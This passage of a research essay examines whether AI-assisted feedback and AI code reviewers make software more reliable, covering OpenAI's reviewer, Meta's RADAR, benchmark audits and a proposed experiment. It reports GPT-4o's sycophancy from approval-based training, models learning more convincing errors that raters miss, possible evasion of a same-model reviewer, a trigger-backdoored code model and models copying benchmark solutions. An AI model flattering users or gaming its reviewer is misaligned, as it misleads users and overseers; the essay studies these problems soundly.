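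The pattern also appeared for restaurant recommendations and course advice. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the chatbot trained with outcomes did better than the one trained on immediate ratings, although its training had covered only shopping. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse than it had before that training. Real people took part only after training, in an online study where the chatbots trained with outcomes gave them better results and left them more satisfied.

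Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the chatbot can influence. The chatbot can make a customer expect an 8K screen, but it can't change the simulated report on the television that arrives. In their analysis, the simulation can contain mistakes without giving the chatbot an incentive to lie, as long as the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. A critic that reads the answer lacks this protection, because a well-written wrong answer might mislead the critic too.

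This is encouraging evidence that better-informed ratings can make a trained model more truthful. It is weaker evidence about human raters, who may ignore or misread the help. The help was unusually easy to use, because a missing screen feature becomes obvious once the television arrives. Without such an outcome to look at, raters would have to rely on critiques or arguments, and nobody has measured in this way how those affect training.

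## Evidence from AI reviewers in everyday use

Software companies use AI reviewers on live work at a larger scale than any experiment. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for outside users. These reviewers mostly act as filters, so their records are evidence about the bugs that reach users rather than about the models that write the code. The bugs occur naturally rather than being planted, but nobody has a verified record of which bugs are in all those changes, and companies tend to publish the figures that are easiest to collect.

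Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, a set of edits that colleagues can examine before the author merges it. An AI reviewer reads the pull request and comments on any bugs it finds, and the author decides what to do about the comments.

### What OpenAI's reviewer reports

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its family of coding models. The reviewer checks every pull request inside the company.

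Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the edited lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. Suppose an edit makes a function return nothing instead of an empty list when it finds no records. The edited lines look fine, but code in another file that loops over the result will now crash. A reviewer with access to all the project's code can find that file, and if it can also execute code, it can run the file and see the crash. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 both abilities, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms, and further training for code review improved the results again.

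OpenAI also chose to have the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the usual terms, it favoured *precision*, the share of comments that are right, over *recall*, the share of bugs that the reviewer reports. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a noisy reviewer, which then protects nobody. They want comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\cdot C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\cdot C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

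Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the cost of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further damage if it's wrong. A comment is worth making when this is above zero, which means that

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}.$$

Suppose that checking a review comment takes 15 minutes and a wrong one wastes another 30. If the bug it reports would take ten hours to deal with later, the comment is worth making if it has more than a 7% chance of being right. If the bug would take one hour, the comment needs a better than even chance. If it would take only 15 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even when it's certainly right, which is why a good reviewer might ignore a typo in someone's private notebook.

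The formula estimates the value of each comment but leaves out the effect of a review with no comments. If developers read code less carefully after such a review, a bug that the reviewer misses is more likely to reach users than before the company had an AI reviewer. In a talk with the same title as the post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), the post's lead author said that people had already begun to rely on the reviewer this way, though she didn't yet consider it a large problem.

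OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses to train Codex. It designs them to catch as many mistakes as possible, because a false alarm in training doesn't waste a developer's time. The checks can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. The deployed reviewer's record is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the feedback Codex learns from.

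### Comments that developers accept

Most of the figures that Trębacz and colleagues report measure approval. The approval is of the reviewer's comments, though, and not of the code.

| Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Authors change their code after 52.7% of comments | Authors' approval of the comments |
| Over 80% of reactions to comments are positive | Approval among developers who chose to react |
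| The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex | How often the reviewer objects |
| Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, against 53% for human-written code | Approval, by who wrote the code |
| Fewer merged changes need bug fixes later (no figure) | An outcome |

Changing code takes more effort than clicking a thumb icon, so the 52.7% is better evidence than the reactions. But Codex often reduced that effort by helping make the change, and code authors can wrongly accept or reject a comment. Trębacz recalls deciding that a comment on her own code was wrong, then discovering an hour later that it was right. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to judge comments, but they found this hard for code they didn't maintain.

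The approval identity from the first section also applies to comments. If authors act on 70% of correct comments and 10% of wrong ones, a 52.7% acceptance rate means that about 71% of comments are correct. If they act on 90% and 30%, about 38% are. These action rates are hypothetical. OpenAI hasn't published the real ones, so the acceptance rate leaves the reviewer's precision quite uncertain. It also gives no information about bugs the reviewer didn't comment on.

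A fall in later bug fixes would be much more direct evidence that software had become more reliable, because it would mean fewer *escaped defects* (bugs that get past review and turn up afterwards). Trębacz and colleagues write that they have "seen fewer cases" but give no number, period or comparison group. Coding models were improving quickly at the time, so the number could have fallen without any help from the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also mention launch-blocking problems that the reviewer caught. Those are real benefits, but they don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

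### When users preferred a worse model

Earlier that year, relying on approval had caused problems for OpenAI in a case that involved no AI helper. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

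The problem got through testing because the tests also relied heavily on approval. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy then and followed the users' preference.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of the effect, so we can't tell how much harm the thumbs ratings did on their own. The main complaint also wasn't about factual correctness. But the episode does show that a large company with several layers of testing can release a worse model because people approve of it. Positive reactions to a code reviewer's comments are the same kind of signal, although developers can find out more easily than most ChatGPT users that they were wrong, since bad code tends to break.

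### When the same model writes and reviews

Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the generator and reviewer may share blind spots. Running the code can expose a mistake they both miss, but only if the reviewer chooses a test that triggers it. Trębacz also worries that the model could learn to write code that the reviewer won't flag.

OpenAI looks for these problems by comparing the reviewer's comments on Codex's code with those on human code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on both. But when the reviewer misses the same bug as Codex, it makes no comment for an author to reject, so the 46% could stay close to the 53% however many bugs it missed. The small difference is also hard to interpret, because authors may care less about code they didn't write.

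A more direct test used bugs in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The researchers varied how much computation the new reviewer could use and counted how many of these bugs it found. It found fewer in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced the computation.

This is some evidence that generated code is harder for the reviewer to check, but the reason is unclear. Codex may have removed the easy bugs while writing, or the two sets of bugs may differ in some other way. The test also can't measure the most important blind spots, because a bug that every version of the reviewer misses never enters the test set. Suppose generated code contains 100 bugs and the earlier reviewer could find only 60 of them. A new reviewer with the same blind spots that finds 80% of the test set would catch about 48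 of the 100.

Controlled tests elsewhere show that a model can often catch its own mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write programs for 116 contest problems, then had each review its own programs and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, which the researchers scored with hidden tests.

| Programs that passed | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
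|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 that had failed and broke 6 that had worked. Claude reviewed the same programs, fixing 26 and breaking 5, but it didn't necessarily do better because it was a different model. Claude was the stronger programmer, and having it review GPT-5.5's programs worked no better than having it write the programs itself. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13, so review by a different model evidently doesn't help much if that model is the weaker programmer.

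*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared which of 150 planted errors different reviewers found. One review by the author model and one by a different model together found 56.7%, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the author model. But the pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so reviewer ability could again explain the gain. Song also found that some of the author model's records were of uncertain origin, so I would put little weight on the exact figures.

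Some models seem to be very poor at finding errors in their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) covers models that translated Python 2 code into Python 3, where dividing 7 by 2 gives 3.5 instead of 3. Self-review caught about 68% of the cases in which a translation silently changed what the code did. One model approved every one of its own errors, while the model that made the most errors caught them all. Several models correctly explained the difference between the two Python versions but then concluded that their translation behaved the same as the original. A company therefore can't judge how well a model reviews its own work by the quality of that work.

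### Meta's low incident rate

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes from RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without waiting for a person. Meta built it because AI tools were producing code faster than people could review it. Over one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the average change roughly doubled in length.

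A change has to pass several stages:

1. Rules exclude sensitive code and check the author or the program that made the change. Some automated sources qualify only if they have caused no incidents in the past 60 days.
2. A statistical model, the Diff Risk Score, predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 5%, 20% or 50% of changes go on.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It approves a change only if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code or editing comments, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
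4. Automated tests have to pass.

People review the changes that RADAR does not approve. Some edits made by fixed scripts skip the AI reviewer because Meta has already vetted the scripts. RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of changes outside RADAR, and developers reversed them at one third the rate.

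It would be a mistake to conclude that RADAR reviews code fifty times better than people do. RADAR takes the changes that are least likely to cause trouble and leaves the dangerous ones to people. Let $\rho$ be the share of changes that contain an incident-causing bug before review, and $e$ the share of those bugs that escape review. The incident rate is $\rho e$, so Meta's ratio is the product of two others:

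$$\frac{1}{50} = \frac{\rho_{\text{RADAR}}}{\rho_{\text{other}}} \times \frac{e_{\text{RADAR}}}{e_{\text{other}}}.$$

Only the last ratio compares the quality of the reviews, and Meta reports neither ratio separately.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), an older study, gives a rough idea of how much the risk score could contribute. At Meta, the half of changes that an early version of the score ranked as riskier accounted for 84.6% of severe incidents. The safer half accounted for 15.4%, so its incident rate was about 1/5.5 of the riskier half's. With the study's best model, it would be about 1/8. Both differences come entirely from sorting changes by risk.

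If sorting contributed only a factor of 5.5, RADAR's reviews would miss about a ninth as large a share of bugs as human reviews do. But RADAR selects changes much more strictly than that. An edit to a comment can hardly cause an incident, whoever reviews it, and a source with no incidents for 60 days is probably safer than its risk score suggests. If RADAR's changes were a hundred times safer before review, its reviews could miss twice as large a share of bugs as human reviews do, and the incident rate would still be one fiftieth.

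Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that the comparison isn't a causal estimate. A somewhat unclear footnote seems to mean that experts examined the incidents and decided that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That is more relevant to review quality than the factor of fifty, though such judgements are difficult to make in hindsight.

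Meta may already have better evidence in its records. It relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Changes between those thresholds went to human reviewers before the switch and became eligible for RADAR afterward, so comparing their incident rates across the two periods would remove much of the difference in risk between human-reviewed and RADAR-reviewed changes. Adams and colleagues report only the rates for all RADAR changes together, which could stay low even if the newly eligible changes had more incidents.

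RADAR's record supports the narrower claim that a company can let a layered system approve many carefully chosen changes with few incidents. That is useful if it frees people to examine the risky changes, but whether they then catch more bugs is a separate question.

### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a whole mid-sized software firm as AI takes over much of its code review. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

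| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share in which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After merging code the company had labelled as AI-written, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. People apparently stopped reading much of the code without any bad results.

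He and his colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it isn't evidence of a gain. The share of changes merged is a weak measure of quality once the reviewers have changed, because lenient reviewers merge more. The company reverts a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, so it would revert 2 in 100 changes whether 4 were faulty and people noticed half of them, or 5 were faulty and people noticed 40%. People may well be slower to notice faults in code they never read.

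The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. By these estimates, each change was less likely to need reversing, but users were exposed to more changes that did. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, but without records linking each fix to the change that caused the bug, nobody can tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

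The study also can't separate the effects of AI review from those of AI coding, since both spread through the company at the same time. The AI reviewers might have been catching many extra bugs introduced by the coding tools, or the tools might have been good enough that the reviewers made little difference.

### Records that could reveal a real gain

A company that wants to know whether its reviewer makes software more reliable should count what goes wrong after approval. Escaped defects are the most direct measure if someone traces each bug back to the change that introduced it. Otherwise, a reviewer that finds old bugs will make the latest code look worse. The company should also track each change for the same length of time, because last week's code has had little chance to cause problems. Reverts are easier to count but miss bugs that developers fix in other ways. Incidents matter more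 than either, but they are rare, and it can be unclear which change caused one.

All of these rates need adjusting for the difficulty of the work. For example, a company might send most of its low-risk changes to an automatic reviewer and most of its high-risk ones to people.

| Invented numbers: incidents / changes | Automatic reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk changes | 18 / 9,000 (0.2%) | 1 / 1,000 (0.1%) |
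| High-risk changes | 20 / 1,000 (2%) | 90 / 9,000 (1%) |
| All changes | 38 / 10,000 (0.38%) | 91 / 10,000 (0.91%) |

The automatic reviewer's overall incident rate is less than half that of the human reviewers, but its rate is twice theirs on both low-risk and high-risk changes. To compare them fairly, the company can calculate both rates for the same mix of work. With equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk changes, the incident rate would be 1.1% for the automatic reviewer and 0.55% for the human reviewers.

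This adjustment works only for differences the company has recorded. Two changes with the same risk score may differ in ways an AI reviewer can detect, and if it approves the safer one and passes the other to a person, the comparison is biased again. Randomly assigning similar changes to different kinds of review would avoid this problem, and companies can do it in live work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that suggested code in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt obliged to check the suggestions, so Meta withdrew the tool and later showed the suggestions in full only to code authors. Those trials measured time, but companies could use the same kind of assignment to compare escaped defects.

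Even a complete record of failures leaves out bugs that nobody has run into yet, such as a security hole that no attacker has found. To find those, experts have to audit a random sample of approved changes, including ones the AI reviewer didn't comment on. The experts shouldn't see the reviewer's verdict before giving their own, and they need enough time to understand the code, since even OpenAI's experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

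## How to design a test that separates real gains from apparent ones

Company records mix the effect of AI assistance with everything else that changed at the same time. A training experiment can isolate that effect by giving copies of one model different kinds of feedback and keeping the rest the same. Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed here, but most of its parts come from published work, mainly the training experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Gao's team.

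### Four kinds of feedback

In the proposed experiment, a model writes programs and raters decide whether each one works. Hidden tests supply the gold labels. The helper writes a critique that lists suspected faults and, where it can, gives an input that should make the program fail, so the rater can try it. Copies of the model then learn from four sets of verdicts on the same programs.

| Copy | Source of the verdicts | What comparing it with the assisted copy shows |
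|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | People alone | Whether the help changes anything |
| Assisted | People who see the critiques | |
| Helper only | The helper's own verdicts | Whether people add anything |
| Extra effort | People alone, with the time or money that the help would cost | Whether the help beats spending more on people |

The extra-effort copy matters because help usually takes extra time or money. If raters need 10 minutes alone and 12 minutes with a critique, some of the benefit may come from the two extra minutes. Raters in the extra-effort group therefore also get 12 minutes, or the researchers spend the same money on second opinions.

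The experiment would run as follows.

1. The researchers divide the problems at random into a training set, a development set and a final test set. Neither the raters nor the helper ever see the hidden tests.
2. The starting model writes programs for the training problems. The researchers assign raters at random to the three human groups, and each group gives 10,000 verdicts. The helper gives 10,000 of its own.
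3. For each set of verdicts, the researchers train a reward model and then train a copy of the starting model against it, with identical settings. They repeat the training three times.
4. They save every copy at a quarter, half, all and twice the planned amount of training.
5. Each saved copy writes programs for the test problems, and the hidden tests score them.
6. Fresh raters, who gave no training verdicts, judge the programs. Half of them see critiques and half don't. As in Wen's study, they don't know which model wrote a program, and nobody judges the same problem twice.

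One more copy should learn directly from gold labels, using problems outside the test set. Critics of Wen's story experiment found that neither the model nor its reward model could see most of the text, so the answers could hardly have improved. If this copy doesn't improve, the set-up has a similar fault, and the differences between the other copies mean little.

The helper needs a check of this kind too, because a failed experiment could mean either that the helper can't detect the errors or that its training failed to elicit the ability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model, Alice, solves problems and another, Bob, criticises or supports her solutions. Bob's reward stopped rising early in training, so the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob on the correct verdicts. He learned to tell her right answers from her wrong ones reasonably well, so the early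 plateau wasn't simply a limit on what he could recognise.

#### When to stop training

Gao's gold scores rose and then fell, so the assisted copy could be ahead at half the planned training and behind at twice that amount. The researchers should publish the scores at every stage, but base the main comparison on a single stage chosen without looking at the test results.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, follow this rule when they decide how much human review an AI agent needs. They pick the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on cases they haven't used. Researchers can choose the stage of training the same way, on the development set. But a company with no gold labels would probably stop where approval is highest, so it's worth also reporting correctness at that point.

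### What each outcome would look like

Suppose the unassisted copy is right on 80% of the test problems, and fresh raters without help accept 90% of its correct programs and 30% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is then 78%. Suppose the assisted copy's is higher, at 81.6%. The table shows four ways this could happen. As in the theoretical section, selection and substitution both mean that training removes the errors raters can see. In selection, correct outputs replace those errors, while in substitution, new and less visible errors do.

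| Invented numbers | Unassisted copy | Real gain | Apparent gain | Selection | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate | 80% | 86% | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| **Approval rate** | **78%** | **81.6%** | **81.6%** | **81.6%** | **81.6%** |
| Missed-error rate | 30% | 30% | 48% | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| Accepted-error rate | 6% | 4.2% | 9.6% | 6% | 7.8% |
| Missed-error rate on problems both copies get wrong, compared with the unassisted copy | | Same | Higher | Same | Higher |

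Approval can't distinguish these cases, and correctness rises with both a real gain and substitution. But the accepted-error rate falls with a real gain, stays level under selection, and rises in the other two cases.

Selection looks like a modest success when measured by correctness, but someone who uses only approved programs would hardly notice it, because the share of those programs that are wrong falls only from 7.7% to 7.4%. With the real gain, in which the help has also exposed some errors that unassisted raters miss, that share falls to 5.1%.

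The bottom row counts only problems that both copies get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. If selection explains the difference, raters will miss the same share of these errors for each copy. If they miss a larger share of the assisted copy's errors, those errors have become more convincing. This comparison leaves out new errors on problems that the unassisted copy gets right, so it should accompany the overall rate.

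#### Fresh raters with help

The raters who see critiques test for a different danger. Training on assisted verdicts rewards errors that both the rater and the helper miss, so the assisted copy may come to make more of the errors that the helper tends to miss.

In a hypothetical example, a helper's critiques cut the missed-error rate from 30% to 20% on the unassisted copy's programs, but only from 35% to 33% on the assisted copy's. The reduction was ten percentage points before training and two after. A company that had tested its helper only on old outputs would greatly overestimate how much the helper now reduces missed errors. Judging the programs with a second helper, from another developer, would show whether the loss was specific to the first.

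### How many outputs the test needs

Small differences need large samples. To compare an error rate $p_1$ in one arm of an experiment with $p_2$ in another, the number of outputs required in each arm is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and 5% significance, which means the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

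| Difference to detect | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Errors fall from 20% to 15% | 900 outputs |
| Errors fall from 20% to 17% | 2,600 outputs |
| Accepted-error rate rises from 6% to 7.8% | 3,100 outputs |
| Missed-error rate rises from 30% to 40% | 350 wrong outputs (1,800 outputs if 20% are wrong) |
| Missed-error rate rises from 30% to 35% | 1,400 wrong outputs (6,900 outputs if 20% are wrong) |

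Detecting the loss of protection in the previous example, from ten points to two, would take about 1,000 wrong programs from each copy, with each program judged once with help and once without.

Published studies are mostly smaller than this. Wen and colleagues had people judge 250 questions per dataset for each model. If the correctness rate were near 50% and the two models' errors were unrelated, a sample of that size would reliably detect only a change of about 12 points or more. So although they found that correctness barely changed, the true rate could have risen or fallen by several points on the story questions.

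Recchia and colleagues used a power calculation to choose 192 participants for their first study, aiming for an 85% chance of detecting a small advantage for assisted people over the model alone. That number suits their main question but not every comparison in the study. Detecting the four-point difference between participants who saw arguments for both answers and those who didn't would take about 2,000 answers per group, and each group gave only 384.

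Testing every copy on the same problems reduces the number of problems needed. Suppose only the unassisted copy fails on 8% of problems, only the assisted copy fails on 5%, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. About 1,100 problems would then be enough to detect the three-point difference, because most of the luck in the choice of problems affects both copies equally.

Other complications push the numbers up:

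- Two training runs on identical feedback don't give identical models. If the error rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, no number of outputs from a single run per arm is enough to detect a three-point fall with 80% power. With three runs, it takes about 6,300 independent outputs per arm.
- Verdicts from one rater resemble each other. If each rater judges 20 wrong programs and the correlation between those verdicts is 0.05, the 350 wrong outputs become about 690.
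- The assisted copy has three rivals. Testing each at a stricter level, to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, takes about a third more outputs.

Repeating the training on the same verdicts also doesn't show how much the results depend on who the raters were. Training each run on verdicts from a different group of raters would show this, although each reward model would have less data.

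Researchers can reduce the number of judgements needed by showing raters a larger share of wrong programs than the model produces. If half the programs were wrong, 350 of 700 judgements would be of wrong programs, and the researchers could reweight the results afterwards to match the true proportions. But raters who notice that half the programs fail may become more suspicious than they would be at work, which would make the missed-error rate look too low.

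### Where gold labels come from and how they fail

Everything above depends on the hidden tests being correct. OpenAI's audits of two popular programming benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) show how risky it is to assume this.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real software projects. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set. OpenAI later re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the problem describes one bug but the tests check three, because the original programmers had fixed all three at once.

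OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good work and much less likely to find tests that accept bad work. Its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also found tests that accept bad work. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the audit estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks check too little, so an incomplete program can pass. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

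The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI found that roughly 30% of the benchmark is broken. Even if the models passed every sound task, at least ten points of their score must come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be good work, but others may reflect tests that check too little or solutions the models had seen before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

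#### What faulty labels do to the experiment

If the hidden tests reject 10% of correct programs and accept 5% of wrong ones, a true fall in the error rate from 20% to 17% appears as a fall from 27% to 24.5%. Detecting it then takes about 4,600 outputs per arm, instead of the 2,600 needed with error-free tests.

The missed-error rate is affected much more. Of every 100 programs, the tests now label 27 as wrong, including 8 that are correct. Raters who accept 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones will seem to miss 48% of errors, not the true 30%. If the model's error rate falls to 17%, the apparent missed-error rate rises to 50%, because a larger share of the programs labeled wrong are correct. Labels that are too strict can therefore make a real gain look partly like an apparent one. Before reporting a rise in missed errors, the researchers should have experts re-examine a sample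 of the programs that raters accepted and the tests rejected.

Models may also have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. All the copies in the proposed experiment start with the same memorized material, so this affects them about equally. A helper that has memorized solutions is a bigger problem, because it could write unusually good critiques of familiar problems. Both the assisted and the helper-only copies would then benefit in a way that wouldn't carry over to new work. The test problems should therefore be newer than the helper's training data.

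#### Proofs, experts and later outcomes

Formal proof avoids some of these faults. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. But the problem must first be translated into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. If a conjecture concerns whole numbers above 1 and the Lean version accidentally includes 0, a model might "disprove" it using 0, which the original conjecture doesn't cover. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses Lean for a set of 68 problems. An earlier Google project had translated 50 of them, and Epoch used AI to translate the other 18. Those 18 translations have passed Epoch's initial review but may still contain errors.

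Expert review works for a wider range of tasks, but it is slow and less dependable than it sounds. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. A later review with AI assistance found many more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. The second reviewers presumably missed many of the same errors as the first, as we would expect if both groups found the same arguments convincing.

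Outcomes such as escaped defects arrive late and leave out failures that nobody has noticed. No single source of gold labels is good enough for an experiment that looks for errors people miss. A practical compromise is to label everything with tests and have experts slowly check a random sample of both passes and failures from every copy.

### When the helper also makes the gold labels

One objection is that gold labels increasingly depend on AI too. Epoch used AI to help find the errors in FrontierMath, and agents based on OpenAI's Codex examined the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If the helper under test also helps make the labels, the results won't show the errors it tends to miss.

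Suppose the unassisted copy is wrong on 20% of problems and the assisted copy on 18%. The helper can't detect the unassisted copy's errors on 5% of all problems, or the assisted copy's on 10%. If the helper labeled the answers, the measured error rates would be 15% and 8%. The experiment would report a seven-point improvement when the true one is two points. The other five points would appear because training had replaced errors the helper can detect with errors it can't.

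OpenAI's second audit sensibly had five engineers judge each suspicious task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the AI's analysis. OpenAI reports that the engineers identified 249 broken tasks, while the agents and the researcher who checked their work identified 200. The gap was largest for tests that check too little, which the engineers found more than twice as often. However, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed.

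The share of FrontierMath problems with identified errors also rose after people became involved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, and the update a month later addressed errors in 42%. The second figure may include less serious errors, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

In the proposed experiment, the helper under test should have no part in the labels. A model from another developer can suggest possible errors, but it may share some blind spots with the helper, as Liu's model judges did, so the random expert checks should involve no AI. If experts re-examine 300 programs labeled correct and find no errors, probably fewer than 1% of all such programs are wrong. Doing this separately for each copy would show whether the labels make one copy look more accurate than it is.

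### Tasks that nobody can check

Companies most want AI-assisted feedback for work that has no reliable gold label, such as judging whether a new model is safe, so researchers can't run the experiment directly on that work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can show that success on a checkable task transfers to a task that can't be scored. In one of their examples, a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, neither the training nor its scores will reveal the problem.

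They suggest two kinds of stand-in with known answers. One is a task that experts can check and the raters can't, which is the idea behind sandwiching. The other is research that people finished after the model's training data ends, so the result exists but the model hasn't seen it. Epoch AI's mathematics problems show that the second kind is feasible. People or AI systems have solved 17 of them, and Epoch AI reports that every solution came after the published knowledge cutoff of every model it has tested.

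Both stand-ins are easier than the tasks they represent in at least one respect. Experts can check the first kind, so its errors are ones that some people recognise. The second, finished research, leaves out projects that failed or whose mistakes nobody has found yet. Little of this research postdates a recent model's training cutoff, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, whose earlier cutoffs leave more to test on.

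The experiment can still test how well a gain carries over to other tasks. The researchers could train the copies on short programs and then, without further feedback, score them on longer programs, problems in unfamiliar fields and finished research. If the assisted copy led by six points on short programs, four on long ones and one on research, a company would have little reason to expect a gain on harder work. A steady lead would be more encouraging, but it couldn't rule out a failure on tasks where every human judge makes the same mistake.

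A helper with an excellent record on planted errors could still fail on errors that arise from training. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It told bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. But it did no better than chance on the convincing errors that arose from the training in Wen's own study.

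### Cost and results that date

The experiment is expensive, but by a rough estimate a large developer could afford the ratings. Shi and colleagues paid people $15 for an hour-long session. At that rate, the 30,000 training verdicts would cost $85,000 if an unassisted verdict takes 10 minutes and an assisted or extra-effort one takes 12. Having fresh raters judge 1,800 programs from each of the four copies, once with help and once without, would add about $40,000. Using experienced programmers at $50 an hour instead would bring the total to a little over $400,000, before expert checks, computing and the larger samples that some comparisons need.

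A university could start smaller by simulating the raters during training. Wen and colleagues checked how well their two-test rule for programs imitated people. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. A simulated rater that reads critiques would need the same check, done separately for correct and incorrect critiques. It could overstate how much critiques help if it copied raters' good decisions but not their over-reliance on critiques.

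The results should also include how much human review a model's outputs need. Chatrath and colleagues found that two AI systems with almost the same accuracy on medical audits (72.8% and 72.5%) needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively, to reach the same reliability target. Two kinds of feedback could likewise produce equally accurate models whose outputs need very different amounts of checking.

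The harder objection is that the results may be out of date by the time the test ends. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. People who could improve a model's work with an AI helper one year might have nothing to add to a stronger model's work the next. Stronger models also make fewer errors, so the experiment has to be larger. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 350 errors requires about 7,000 outputs.

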